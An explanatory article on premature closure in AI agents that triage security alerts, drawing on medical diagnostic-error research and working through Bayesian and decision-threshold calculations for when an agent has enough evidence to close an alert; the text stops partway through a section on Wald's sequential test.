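# Premature closure in AI triage of alerts and incidents

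## What premature closure is and how AI agents triage alerts

Premature closure is the error of ending an investigation with a conclusion that the evidence gathered so far does not support. Medical researchers have studied it for decades as a cause of wrong diagnoses. The same error now appears in AI agents that sort security alerts and look for the causes of computer outages. An agent here is a language model that calls tools, such as log searches, and uses each result to choose the next step. Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by investigating endlessly or passing every case to a person when someone needs to act.

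In an invented example, an administrator's account logs in to a company's file server at 2:40 on a Tuesday morning and runs a command that lists every account with administrator rights. There is no record of the account running that command before. A monitoring tool produces an alert, a notice that something matched a suspicious or abnormal pattern.

Someone may have stolen the administrator's password and be looking for more powerful accounts to take over. The administrator may have written an audit script last week and scheduled it to run at night. Or the monitoring rule may be faulty, perhaps because it reads the server's clock in the wrong time zone and flags an ordinary afternoon login as a night-time one. A stolen password calls for locking the account within minutes, a scheduled script needs no response, and a faulty rule needs repair. The alert text would be the same in all three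 cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the address the login came from, the server's list of scheduled jobs, and the account's activity on earlier nights and after this login.

### Premature closure and related errors

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, an analysis of 100 cases of medical error, defines premature closure as the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) defines it as accepting a diagnosis before obtaining proof of it. For alerts, the two definitions mean much the same thing. An agent closes the night-time case prematurely if it reports a scheduled script as the cause while a stolen password still fits everything it has found.

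Premature closure is easy to confuse with several related errors, which Brady lists separately. Anchoring means giving an early explanation too much weight when later evidence arrives. An agent is anchoring if it settles on the scheduled script as the explanation, then sees that the login came from a foreign address and attributes this to travel. Confirmation bias affects which evidence the agent chooses. It searches for scheduled jobs, which could support its explanation, and ignores records that could refute it. Radiologists also speak of "satisfaction of search", the tendency to stop looking for abnormalities after finding one. In the night-time case, an agent might discover that the monitoring rule has a time-zone fault and never check whether the login was also a theft.

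Premature closure is about when an agent stops investigating, which distinguishes it from anchoring and confirmation bias. An anchored agent may keep searching for an hour, while an agent that favors no explanation may still close an alert too early because it ran one search and wrote a verdict. Satisfaction of search also means stopping too soon, but in that case the first finding may be fully proved, like the time-zone fault, and the error is failing to look for a second one.

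In practice the errors reinforce one another. According to *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a doctor who has anchored on a first idea can recover by seeking more data for and against it, but premature closure ends that search early and confirmation bias distorts it. Researchers also define the boundaries between these errors differently. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, counted confirmation bias as part of premature closure. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, argue that premature closure is a consequence of the confidence a doctor places in an early, biased hypothesis, and not itself a bias. If the same holds for agents, telling one to investigate for longer may help little unless its early confidence also changes.

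An unsupported conclusion is also different from a wrong one. Suppose the agent sees the word "audit" in the command, reports a scheduled script and closes the case, and the command did come from a scheduled script. The closure is still premature, because the agent would have reached the same verdict if a thief had run the command. A conclusion can also have reasonable support when the agent reaches it and still be wrong. An agent might find the script in the list of scheduled jobs, match it to an approved change request and confirm that the login came from the usual machine, but miss that an intruder had tampered with the script the day before.

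An agent's accuracy therefore does not measure premature closure, especially when nearly every alert is harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. An agent that dismissed every alert there without reading it would be right about 9,999 times in 10,000.

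### Security operations centres and outage work

Large organisations handle alerts in a security operations centre (SOC), which comprises the staff, procedures and software used to monitor their systems for attacks. John Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes the work as collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating those that matter and responding to real threats. Triage is the first decision about what an alert probably is, how urgent it is and who should handle it.

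First-tier analysts in a SOC triage alerts. The second tier investigates incidents in more depth, and the third does forensic work and hunts for threats that raised no alert. A first-tier analyst reviewing the night-time login can close the alert, which means ending the investigation with a stated conclusion. Dismissing an alert means closing it as harmless, and usually nobody looks at it again. The analyst can also escalate the alert, passing it to another analyst or to a more thorough investigation.

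Organisations most want help with the first tier. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that large companies receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Analysts under this pressure take shortcuts of their own. Ndichu and colleagues mention rules that suppress whole classes of alert, and skimming alerts by the severity score the tool assigned.

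Two numbers describe how well triage works. The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that triage dismisses. The investigation load is the share of all alerts that it escalates to people. An agent could bring the first to zero by escalating every alert, or the second to zero by dismissing every alert, but a useful agent has to keep both low. Each further check it makes before deciding also takes time, during which an intruder may be active.

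Teams that keep websites and other services running face a similar problem, but their evidence is mainly logs, metrics and traces. Logs are time-stamped records of individual events, such as an error message or a login. Metrics are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as memory use or the number of requests per second. Traces record which programs handled a single request and how long each one took. When a service fails, the team carries out root-cause analysis, which means looking for the fault that started the incident rather than the symptoms that followed. For example, a shop's payment page might time out because its database is slow, and the database might be slow because a new release floods it with requests. An investigator who stops at the slow database has named a symptom. An agent doing this work normally finishes by naming a cause, whereas a security agent finishes by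 dismissing or escalating an alert.

### How an agent investigates an alert

The basic loop is the same in both settings. The agent reads the alert and forms a first explanation. It queries logs or other data, compares the results with the explanation, and keeps or revises it. Then it either queries again or stops and reports.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a small version in which each step is open to inspection. The alert in their experiment said only "Suspicious behaviour". Before the language model did anything, the system ran a fixed overview query on the records of Suricata, a program that checks network traffic for known attack patterns. The query returned the number of events and alerts, the rules that had fired most often and the busiest network addresses. Three separate calls to the same language model followed,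 each with its own instructions:

1. The investigator read the alert and the overview and chose what to look up. It could pick up to four ready-made queries and write one database query of its own, and it had to include a keyword search of the plain-text logs.
2. The summariser condensed the alert, the overview and the search results into a short account.
3. The verdict step read that account and nothing else. It answered "malicious", "benign", "uncertain" or "requires further investigation".

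The last answer sent the case back to the investigator for another round. The researchers limited the process to two rounds to keep the experiment simple. On logs from one web server, covering a period of attack and a quiet period, the same models gave significantly more accurate verdicts with the workflow than without it.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several agents. One agent assigns the alert to one or more of seven procedures, including one for unusual logins and one for commands. Other agents carry out the procedures by querying user records and logs, and a final agent weighs the results and writes the report. If any procedure yields grounds for escalation, the whole alert counts as actionable. Otherwise the final agent picks one of four labels: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed detection rule, faulty data, or undetermined for lack of evidence.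 In the night-time login example, the audit script would be expected behaviour, the time-zone fault a flawed rule, and the stolen password grounds for escalation.

### Where closure can come too early

The trouble can start with the agent's first explanation, because it determines what the agent looks up. Eilertsen and colleagues' instructions to the investigator describe password abuse as repeated failed logins, attempts concentrated on a few addresses, and attempts with many usernames. Those are signs of someone guessing passwords. A thief who already has the right password logs in at the first attempt, so searches based on that description would probably find nothing in the night-time case. Assigning alerts to procedures in CORTEX carries the same risk. If the first agent treats the alert as only about commands, no later agent checks where the login came from.

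An agent can also misread search results, since many of them fit more than one explanation. Administrators and intruders use the same commands, so finding that the command is a standard maintenance tool does little to show whether its use was malicious. An empty result is especially easy to misread. It means that the search ran correctly and found no records, not that the search failed. Even a correct search covers only the data it was given. Eilertsen and colleagues supplied logs from 25 minutes before the alert to 5 minutes after it, which was a sensible window for their test. In the night-time case, such a window could not show whether the same command had run at 2:40 on earlier nights. Those earlier runs would be among the best evidence for a scheduled job.

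The number of tool calls an agent makes before it stops also matters. Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single agent that had the same tools and tool-call limit. The single agent averaged 1.3 calls per alert, and CORTEX averaged 3.1. A low count does not prove premature closure, since one call is enough for some alerts, but one call would rarely be enough to tell whether an alert came from a theft, a script or a faulty rule.

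An agent can also investigate reasonably but overstate its findings in the verdict, presenting as established what the evidence only suggests. The design of Eilertsen and colleagues illustrates this risk because its verdict step receives a summary but not the search results. If the summary describes the command as "routine maintenance" and omits that nobody checked the list of scheduled jobs, the verdict step cannot detect the gap.

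An agent that must answer either "malicious" or "benign" cannot accurately report an open case. CORTEX offers "undetermined" but classes it as non-actionable, so an alert with too little evidence does not become an incident for people to investigate. Although the label is accurate, an intruder behind the alert would benefit as much as if the agent had dismissed it.

### Deployment in 2026

By 2026 most security teams used AI in some form, though far fewer let it work alone. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 security staff used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. These figures cover everything from chatbots to older statistical detectors, so they give an upper limit for agents. In a survey on agents by the security company Flashpoint, 25% of teams actively used them and another 20% were running a pilot,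 according to *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026). *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* (Sandle, 2026) describes the same survey as covering threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods, which is a narrower field than triage.

Estimates of how independently AI agents work vary with the question asked. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a survey of 536 people whose organisations used AI or planned to. Among the 78% already using it for security, 7% called their deployment fully autonomous, meaning it ran with very little oversight. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells agents for alert triage, in which 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. The two results are compatible if many of those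 agents investigate alone and then hand their verdict to a person.

Flashpoint's respondents gave agents tasks ranging from looking up information and ranking alerts to blocking network addresses. Many were wary of going further, and one told the company that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". Even ranking alerts may not be safe. Dropzone's respondents said that 55% of alerts are never investigated. In a SOC like that, an agent that puts the night-time login near the bottom of the queue has in effect dismissed it, even if it has no authority to dismiss alerts.

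Few organisations would notice if an AI agent dismissed alerts too quickly. In Bromiley's survey, only 25% of respondents tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught. Time and cost savings were the most common measure of success, at 45%, and an agent that dismisses alerts too quickly would score well on both. About two-thirds of respondents said that an AI security tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 37% were confident in AI triage without human involvement.

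## What medical research has found about premature closure

Premature closure is well known largely because of a 2005 study by Graber and colleagues, *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*. They collected 100 cases in which internists, doctors who specialise in adult disease, had made a wrong, late or missed diagnosis. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety cases involved injury, and 33 patients died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed what had contributed to each error.

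The researchers judged seven of the 100 errors to be nobody's fault. For the other 93, they listed 548 contributing factors, nearly six per case. System failures, such as inefficient procedures or poor communication, contributed to 65% of the 100 errors, and failures of thinking contributed to 74%. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports that 19% came from the system alone and 28% from thinking alone. Excluding the seven no-fault errors, that leaves 46% in which both contributed.

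Graber and colleagues sorted errors in thinking into faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis, which means mishandling information already collected. Premature closure, a failure of synthesis, was the most common single cause, and faulty knowledge was uncommon.

The method may partly explain that ranking. A patient's record contains the diagnosis and the tests the doctor ordered, so a reviewer can see that an alternative is missing. The reviewer will find it much harder to tell whether the doctor considered the alternative and rejected it, never thought of it, or knew too little about the disease to recognise it. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) points out that doctors rarely document the steps of their reasoning and may not be aware of them. Braun and colleagues suggest that some of the errors Graber's team attributed to premature closure were really gaps in knowledge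 that the available information could not reveal.

Braun and colleagues had more evidence to work with. Their 88 medical students diagnosed eight cases of breathlessness on a platform that logged every screen they opened, and wrote down their reasons for each diagnosis. The students got 304 of 704 diagnoses wrong. Poor diagnostic skills, such as misreading an X-ray, accounted for 24% of the errors and inadequate knowledge for 16%. Premature closure and confirmation bias together accounted for 10%. Students know less than specialists, so the difference from Graber's results cannot be due to method alone. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, which also drew on doctors' own explanations of their reasoning, premature closure was among the three most common types of error.

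### What doctors say about their own errors

Doctors also blame premature closure for their own past mistakes, but how often they do so varies widely between studies. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 doctors to recall their most memorable diagnostic error and pick the biases behind it from a list of ten. The doctors chose about three each. Anchoring came first, at 60.0%, and premature closure second, at 58.5%. Kunitomo, Harada and Watari (2022), in *Cognitive biases encountered by physicians in the emergency room*, used the same ten biases in an online survey of 387 doctors about emergency room errors. Overconfidence came first, at 22.5%, and premature closure was not in the top four.

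The percentages are hard to compare because those in the emergency-room survey add up to about 100 and so seem to count one bias per case. That does not explain why the ranking changed. Kunitomo and colleagues suspect that the doctors' memories affected it, because the doctors recalled cases they had struggled with, and someone who struggles over a case has usually not closed it quickly. The list of ten also had no entry for missing knowledge, although Watari's trainees named lack of knowledge and experience as the main reason for their errors.

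### The problem of hindsight

Graber's team defined a diagnostic error as a diagnosis that was delayed, wrong or missed "as judged from the eventual appreciation of more definitive information". This definition is sensible for counting errors but poor for explaining them, because a reviewer who knows the right answer will find it obvious that the doctor should have kept looking.

In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) measured this effect. They gave eight written cases and a list of biases to 37 physicians recruited from a society devoted to improving diagnosis, and asked which biases each case contained. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement on which biases were present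 was close to chance, with scores from 0.000 to 0.044 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Studies that start from known errors also leave out doctors who stop just as early but happen to be right, so they can't measure how often stopping early leads to harm. The simulation study *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* avoids this problem by including successes. In 70 sessions, 25 doctors in their first year after medical school treated a simulated patient in an emergency, such as internal bleeding after surgery. Actors played the other staff, and the nurse asked "what are you thinking?" when a doctor started treatment without naming a diagnosis. Two specialists then rated the recordings.

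The study found premature closure in 55 of the 70 sessions (78.6%), yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57. At least 42 sessions therefore had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis, since only 13 ended without one. Ending the search early often did no visible damage, at least in scenarios that most of the doctors could solve. The rate of premature closure did not fall significantly over the year, although teamwork and leadership improved.

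The specialists still knew the correct diagnosis when they rated the recordings. Their questionnaire also doesn't clearly separate anchoring from premature closure, because one of its two questions on premature closure is whether the doctor tended to anchor on a conspicuous feature early on. The study's finding that the two errors went together may partly reflect that wording.

### An experiment with misleading findings

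Al Essa and colleagues planted misleading information in written cases and timed how long medical students spent reading, so they didn't need to reconstruct anyone's thinking. A misleading clue might lead students to settle on an answer and skim the rest, or it might make them read more slowly as they weighed two competing explanations.

The 58 participants were fourth-year students at a university in the United Arab Emirates. Each diagnosed 12 cases based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Four cases had no misleading finding, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end. In one case, a patient with cirrhosis of the liver had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, which could lead some students to diagnose a return of the cancer. The history, the physical examination and the laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded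 the time spent on each. Two experts scored each diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0). They also noted which wrong answers matched the misleading finding.

| Misleading finding | Mean accuracy | Errors matching the finding | Reading time, seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.269 | 0.129 | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.110 | 0.330 | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.168 | 0.302 | 0.463 |

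These means are a better guide than the paper's percentages, which do not match them exactly. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 61% and 36%, but the falls calculated from the means are about 59% and 38%. It also reports that matching errors rose by around 60%, when they more than doubled.

A misleading finding significantly lowered the students' accuracy whether it came early or late, and the two positions did not differ significantly. Reading time fell significantly only when the finding came early. On a 150-word case, the students would have spent about 65 seconds instead of 74. Reading time fell most on the physical examination, from 0.486 to 0.410 seconds per word. That screen came after the early misleading finding, so the students were hurrying through evidence that might have helped them correct the error.

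The study by Al Essa and colleagues is some of the most direct evidence that an early clue can cut an investigation short, but it does not show that reading less caused the wrong answers. When the findings came at the end, students made almost as many matching errors without a significant fall in reading time, so a clue can mislead people who have read the whole case at their normal pace. The researchers also accept that confirmation bias could explain the faster reading, if students skimmed the later screens to find support for their first idea.

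The instructions may have exaggerated the effect, because they came close to encouraging premature closure. The researchers told students to imagine a busy emergency room and to work as fast as they could without losing accuracy. They also told them that first impressions are often correct. In addition, the participants were students reading short texts, not doctors examining patients. Even without a misleading finding they scored only 0.269, so many of them probably knew too little to solve the cases at any speed.

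### Flawed habits or missing knowledge

Researchers have argued for years about why doctors settle on a diagnosis too early. Many blame biased habits of thought. On this view, a doctor forms a quick, effortless first impression (System 1 thinking), and slower, deliberate reasoning (System 2) fails to correct it. *Teaching Critical Thinking* defends the importance of bias as a cause of error against Geoffrey Norman, a Canadian medical education researcher who leads the opposing side. The bias explanation remains influential in teaching. A 2026 guide for medical teachers, *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, attributes errors largely to bias rather than to gaps in knowledge.

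Norman, Henk Schmidt, Silvia Mamede and others think the main problem is that doctors lack knowledge, especially of the findings that distinguish similar-looking diseases. A doctor who has never learned how heart failure and pneumonia differ on examination has little reason to keep both in mind, and to an observer this looks like a failure to consider alternatives. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues therefore treat knowledge as central to diagnostic skill in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*.

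*Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) sets out the evidence against quick thinking being the main source of error. Several studies have found that correct diagnoses tend to be the fast ones, whereas slower doctors should be more accurate if quick thinking were the main problem. Extra time also had little effect when experimenters controlled it. In one study, doctors looked at heart tracings and chest X-rays for between 1 and 20 seconds. With more time they correctly identified slightly more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, so overall accuracy barely changed between 5 and 20 seconds. However, fast doctors may have had easier cases or known more, and looking at an image for a few seconds is very different from an investigation in which the doctor can order new tests.

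Al Essa and colleagues side with Norman. They cite their earlier experiments, in which misleading information had no effect on doctors who knew the findings that distinguish similar diseases. Their new experiment cannot test this explanation, because they neither measured nor varied the students' knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that a lack of knowledge is not the cause of premature closure. Graber's team rarely found faulty knowledge among experienced doctors, although their method could have missed it. In the simulation study, all the new doctors knew how the conditions in the scenarios present, yet most closed prematurely. They may still have lacked the more specific knowledge needed to tell one condition from another. Braun and colleagues note that premature closure seems to become more prominent with expertise, which is the opposite of what one would expect if ignorance caused it.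 But that comparison uses premature closure's share of all errors, which would rise if experts made far fewer mistakes from ignorance, even if premature closure became no more frequent.

The two explanations can both be true of the same doctor, but they imply different remedies. If bad habits cause the errors, warning doctors about bias or making them slow down should reduce errors in all kinds of cases. If doctors lack knowledge, general warnings should help little, and information about the diseases in question should help more.

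### Trials of the remedies

Training about bias has mostly failed to improve diagnosis. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a trial in which Sherbino's team randomly assigned senior medical students to instruction in "cognitive forcing", a set of mental routines for catching one's own biases. The trained students made as many diagnostic errors as the others. Checklists of biases also failed to improve the reading of electrocardiograms. The 2026 teaching guide cites a more favourable study, in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a comparison group on five cases designed to provoke those biases. But that study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed from the start, and cases built around the biases just taught are an easy test of the training.

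General checklists for diagnosis often include a reminder to consider alternatives and a diagnostic time-out, which is a planned pause to reconsider a diagnosis before acting on it. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) note in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* that research had not shown general checklists to reduce errors substantially. Studies of slower diagnosis have not had better results.

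Kämmer and colleagues ran their own trial to test whether a list of specific diseases works better. They randomly assigned 90 medical students to different forms of help in diagnosing six simulated patients who were short of breath. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. Another group was prompted to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The remaining students received the same prompt and a list of 17 possible diagnoses, with a warning that it might be incomplete. The list contained the correct diagnosis for half of their cases.

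Accuracy was 49% in the control group, 75% with the correct diagnosis on the list, and 43% with an incomplete list, which was not significantly different from the control group. With the prompt alone, accuracy was 53%. Adjusted for case difficulty, the prompt's estimated benefit was 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5 to 14). The researchers had planned the trial to detect large effects, so a modest benefit is possible.

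Students who received only the prompt wrote down the correct diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it in only 53%. In some cases, then, they considered the correct diagnosis and rejected it. A longer list of alternatives will not solve this problem, which is different from failing to consider the diagnosis at all.

Incomplete lists also slowed students down without making them more accurate. Students spent an average of 4 minutes 20 seconds on a case with an incomplete list, compared with 2 minutes 59 seconds without help. Their confidence rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale whether or not the list contained the correct diagnosis, and they did not order more tests.

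In deliberate reflection, a method developed by Mamede and Schmidt, the doctor returns to the case and writes down the findings that support the working diagnosis and those that do not fit it. The doctor then does the same for each plausible alternative before choosing a diagnosis. Across trials, guided reflection of this kind has improved diagnostic decisions with a pooled effect size of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52), a small to moderate benefit by the usual conventions.

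Studies differ on whether reasoning interventions improve diagnosis. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) reviewed earlier trials and concluded that guided reflection and cognitive forcing both helped consistently. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested a short and a long version of guided reflection with 186 students, and neither made them more accurate than giving their first impressions. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies of reasoning tools intended for use at work, including checklists, and estimated a small improvement in accuracy.

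On balance, the trials fit the knowledge explanation better, because general warnings helped little and a list containing the right disease helped a great deal. Reflection is harder to classify, because it both slows doctors down and makes them compare what they know about specific diseases. If reflection works because of that knowledge, it should fail when people know too little to make the comparison, which could explain Lambe's result with students.

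### What may carry over to software agents

Some of the conditions that doctors blame for their errors do not apply to software. In Kunitomo's survey, 43.2% of doctors cited working hours and 27.1% cited fatigue. A security agent that starts each alert afresh does not tire as the night goes on, but its operators can still pressure it to finish quickly by limiting the number of searches it may run.

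Early misleading clues may well affect agents too. An agent would read a misleading phrase in the alert at the start of its investigation, which is when such a clue made the students read less. Suppose the alert about the administrator's night-time login included a true note that an audit was due that week. The note would not be evidence of who had logged in, but it could lead the agent to settle on the scheduled script as the explanation before checking the login address.

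Missing knowledge is another likely cause, although agents may lack a different kind of knowledge. A language model can know a lot about password theft and still not know which server a particular company uses for its audit scripts. That local fact could distinguish a theft from a scheduled job. Operators might give agents a list of common explanations for each type of alert, much as Kämmer's team did for breathlessness. If agents respond as the students did, the list will help when it includes the true cause but may only make them more confident when it doesn't.

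Reading time per word has no direct equivalent for a language model, which processes all the text it receives. The number of searches an agent runs after forming its first explanation would be a closer measure. Agents are easier to study than people in other ways. Al Essa and colleagues could not give a student all three versions of a case, because the student would have remembered it, but researchers can give an agent all three and clear its memory between them. They can also record every search and result, so a reviewer who doesn't yet know how the case turned out can judge whether the evidence justified closing the alert.

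## How much evidence is enough to close a case

Whether an agent had enough evidence to close an alert depends on how probable each explanation was given the results, and on how bad a mistake would have been. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities, and decision theory combines them with the severity of a mistake. The figures here for the night-time login are invented, but a security team could substitute its own.

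### Updating several explanations at once

An investigator begins with a prior for each explanation, which is its probability before any search. Suppose 10% of past alerts like the one at 2:40 came from attackers with a stolen password, 70% from scheduled jobs and 20% from faulty rules. The agent then searches the logs for follow-on activity, such as the account copying files in bulk or creating new accounts.

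Each explanation also has a likelihood, which is the probability of getting that search result if the explanation is true. If the alert is harmless, the search finds nothing with probability 0.95, whether the cause is a scheduled job or a faulty rule. If there is an attack, the likelihood depends on how much the search covers. A thorough search of every server for the rest of the night finds nothing with probability 0.1, while a narrow search of only the file server for the next five minutes finds nothing with probability 0.7.

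Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. For explanations H₁ to Hₙ and a result E, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ)]

If a thorough search finds nothing, the products are 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.010 for an attack, 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 for a scheduled job and 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.190 for a faulty rule. They add up to 0.865, so the probability of an attack is 0.010 ÷ 0.865, or about 1.2%.

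| Explanation | Before the search | Thorough search, empty | Narrow search, empty | Search failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 10% |
| Scheduled job | 70% | 76.9% | 71.9% | 70% |
| Faulty rule | 20% | 22.0% | 20.5% | 20% |

A failed search is not evidence for or against any explanation if it was equally likely to fail under all of them. But if intruders sometimes shut down the logging, a search is more likely to fail when there has been an intrusion, so the failure is some evidence of one.

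The empty searches also did not help distinguish between the two harmless explanations. A scheduled job stayed 3.5 times as probable as a faulty rule, because an empty result was equally likely under either explanation. After the thorough search, an agent that named a scheduled job as the cause would still have a 23% chance of being wrong. The agent may have enough evidence to dismiss the alert as harmless, but it would need to check the server's list of jobs to name the cause.

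### The threshold for dismissing an alert

Suppose a missed attack costs 100 units, and an analyst's review costs 2 and always catches an attack. If the probability of an attack is p, dismissing the alert has an expected cost of 100 × p, while escalating it costs 2, so the agent should dismiss the alert only when p is below 2%. The thorough empty search justifies dismissal, but the narrow and failed searches do not.

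This reasoning comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the basic threshold as:

threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. In the login example, escalating a real attack saves 98 units and escalating a harmless alert wastes 2, which gives 1 ÷ (1 + 98/2), or 2%.

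People asked directly for a threshold tend to give a much higher figure than the calculated one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis. Calculated thresholds were around a 2–3% probability of disease, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. This may be because doctors mind causing harm by treating a healthy patient more than allowing it by leaving a sick one untreated. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

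An instruction to escalate alerts that are "probably" attacks could cause a similar problem. If the agent takes "probably" to mean more than 50%, its threshold is 25 times too high for these costs. Different alerts also need different thresholds. One study inferred doctors' thresholds for tuberculosis in patients with HIV from their decisions on hypothetical cases. The thresholds were 3.4% for unstable hospital patients and 79.6% for stable ones. Similarly, if a missed attack on a spare test machine cost only 10 units, the agent could dismiss the alert at any probability below 20%.

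Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the formula works only if the probability and the costs are independent. Doctors break this condition when they define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. A security team would break it by lowering the probability of an attack because most stolen passwords lead to no damage, and then lowering the cost of a missed attack for the same reason. The team would be counting the same fact twice and would dismiss too many alerts.

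### What another search is worth

An agent can also postpone the decision and look for more evidence. Pauker and Kassirer derived two further thresholds for this choice. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is useful only between the two, where its result can change the decision. In the form given by de Rooij and colleagues, the thresholds are:

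testing threshold = (1 − Sp) × H ÷ [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = Sp × H ÷ [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

Se is the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects the disease when present. Sp is its specificity, the chance that it is negative when the disease is absent. Both searches have a specificity of 0.95, but the thorough search has a sensitivity of 0.9 and the narrow one 0.3. The thorough search is therefore useful when the probability of an attack is between 0.11% and 16.2%, and the narrow one only between 0.34% and 2.7%. At 10%, the narrow search on its own is worthless, because the agent should escalate whether or not the search finds anything.

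These formulas leave out the cost of the test. To decide whether a test is worth running, the agent also needs to know how much the result could save. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) uses the value of perfect information as an upper limit on that saving. Suppose the agent has run the narrow search and found nothing, so the probability of an attack is 7.6%. Escalating now costs 2. If the agent could learn the truth, it would escalate only real attacks, at an average cost of 0.076 × 2, or about 0.15. Perfect information would therefore save about 1.85, so no search that costs more than that is worth running.

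Now suppose a second search is available at a price of 0.3. It covers the other servers and brings the combined chance of missing an attacker's traces down to 0.1. The first search misses 70% of attacks, so the second must miss one in seven of those (0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1). If the alert is harmless, the second search also comes back empty 95% of the time. The agent will dismiss the alert if it finds nothing and escalate it otherwise. Its expected cost has three parts:

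- The search itself costs 0.30.
- The chance that there is an attack and the second search misses it too is 0.0757 × 1/7, or about 1.08%. At 100 units for a missed attack, this adds 1.08.
- The chance that the search finds something is about 11.1%, counting both real attacks and false alarms. At 2 units per review, this adds 0.22.

The total is about 1.60, compared with 2 for escalating at once, so the second search is worth running. If it finds nothing, the probability of an attack falls to 1.2% and the agent can dismiss the alert.

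This calculation leaves out the damage an intruder might do during the search. The search saves 0.397 units on average, and 7.57% of such cases are attacks, so it stops being worthwhile if the delay adds more than about 5.2 units of damage per attack (0.397 ÷ 0.0757). A temporary measure, such as suspending the account during the search, could keep the added damage below that level.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can overlook a useful plan. Before any search, the narrow search seems worthless because no result from it would change the decision. But running the narrow search, and then the second search if the first finds nothing, has an expected loss of 1.63 plus whatever the narrow search itself adds. If that addition is small, this plan is better than escalating at once.

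*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) describes a simple rule for agents that compares stopping now with calling one more tool and then stopping. The agent continues only if the expected gain per unit of cost is high enough. If a task succeeds only with a complete set of tools, the next tool has value under this rule only if it might complete the set. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) instead treats all the exploratory steps and the final commitment as one sequential decision problem. This requires more calculation, but it can find plans in which two searches are useful only together.

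### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald dealt with a closely related problem in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His test decides between two hypotheses from observations that arrive one at a time, without fixing their number in advance. After each result, the investigator updates a likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(all results so far | attack) ÷ P(all results so far | harmless)

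The investigator escalates if Λ rises to an upper limit, dismisses if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise collects another result. The limits depend on the error rates the investigator will accept. If α is the chance of escalating a harmless alert and β the chance of dismissing a real attack, they are approximately:

upper limit = (1 − β) ÷ α

lower limit = β ÷ (1 − α)

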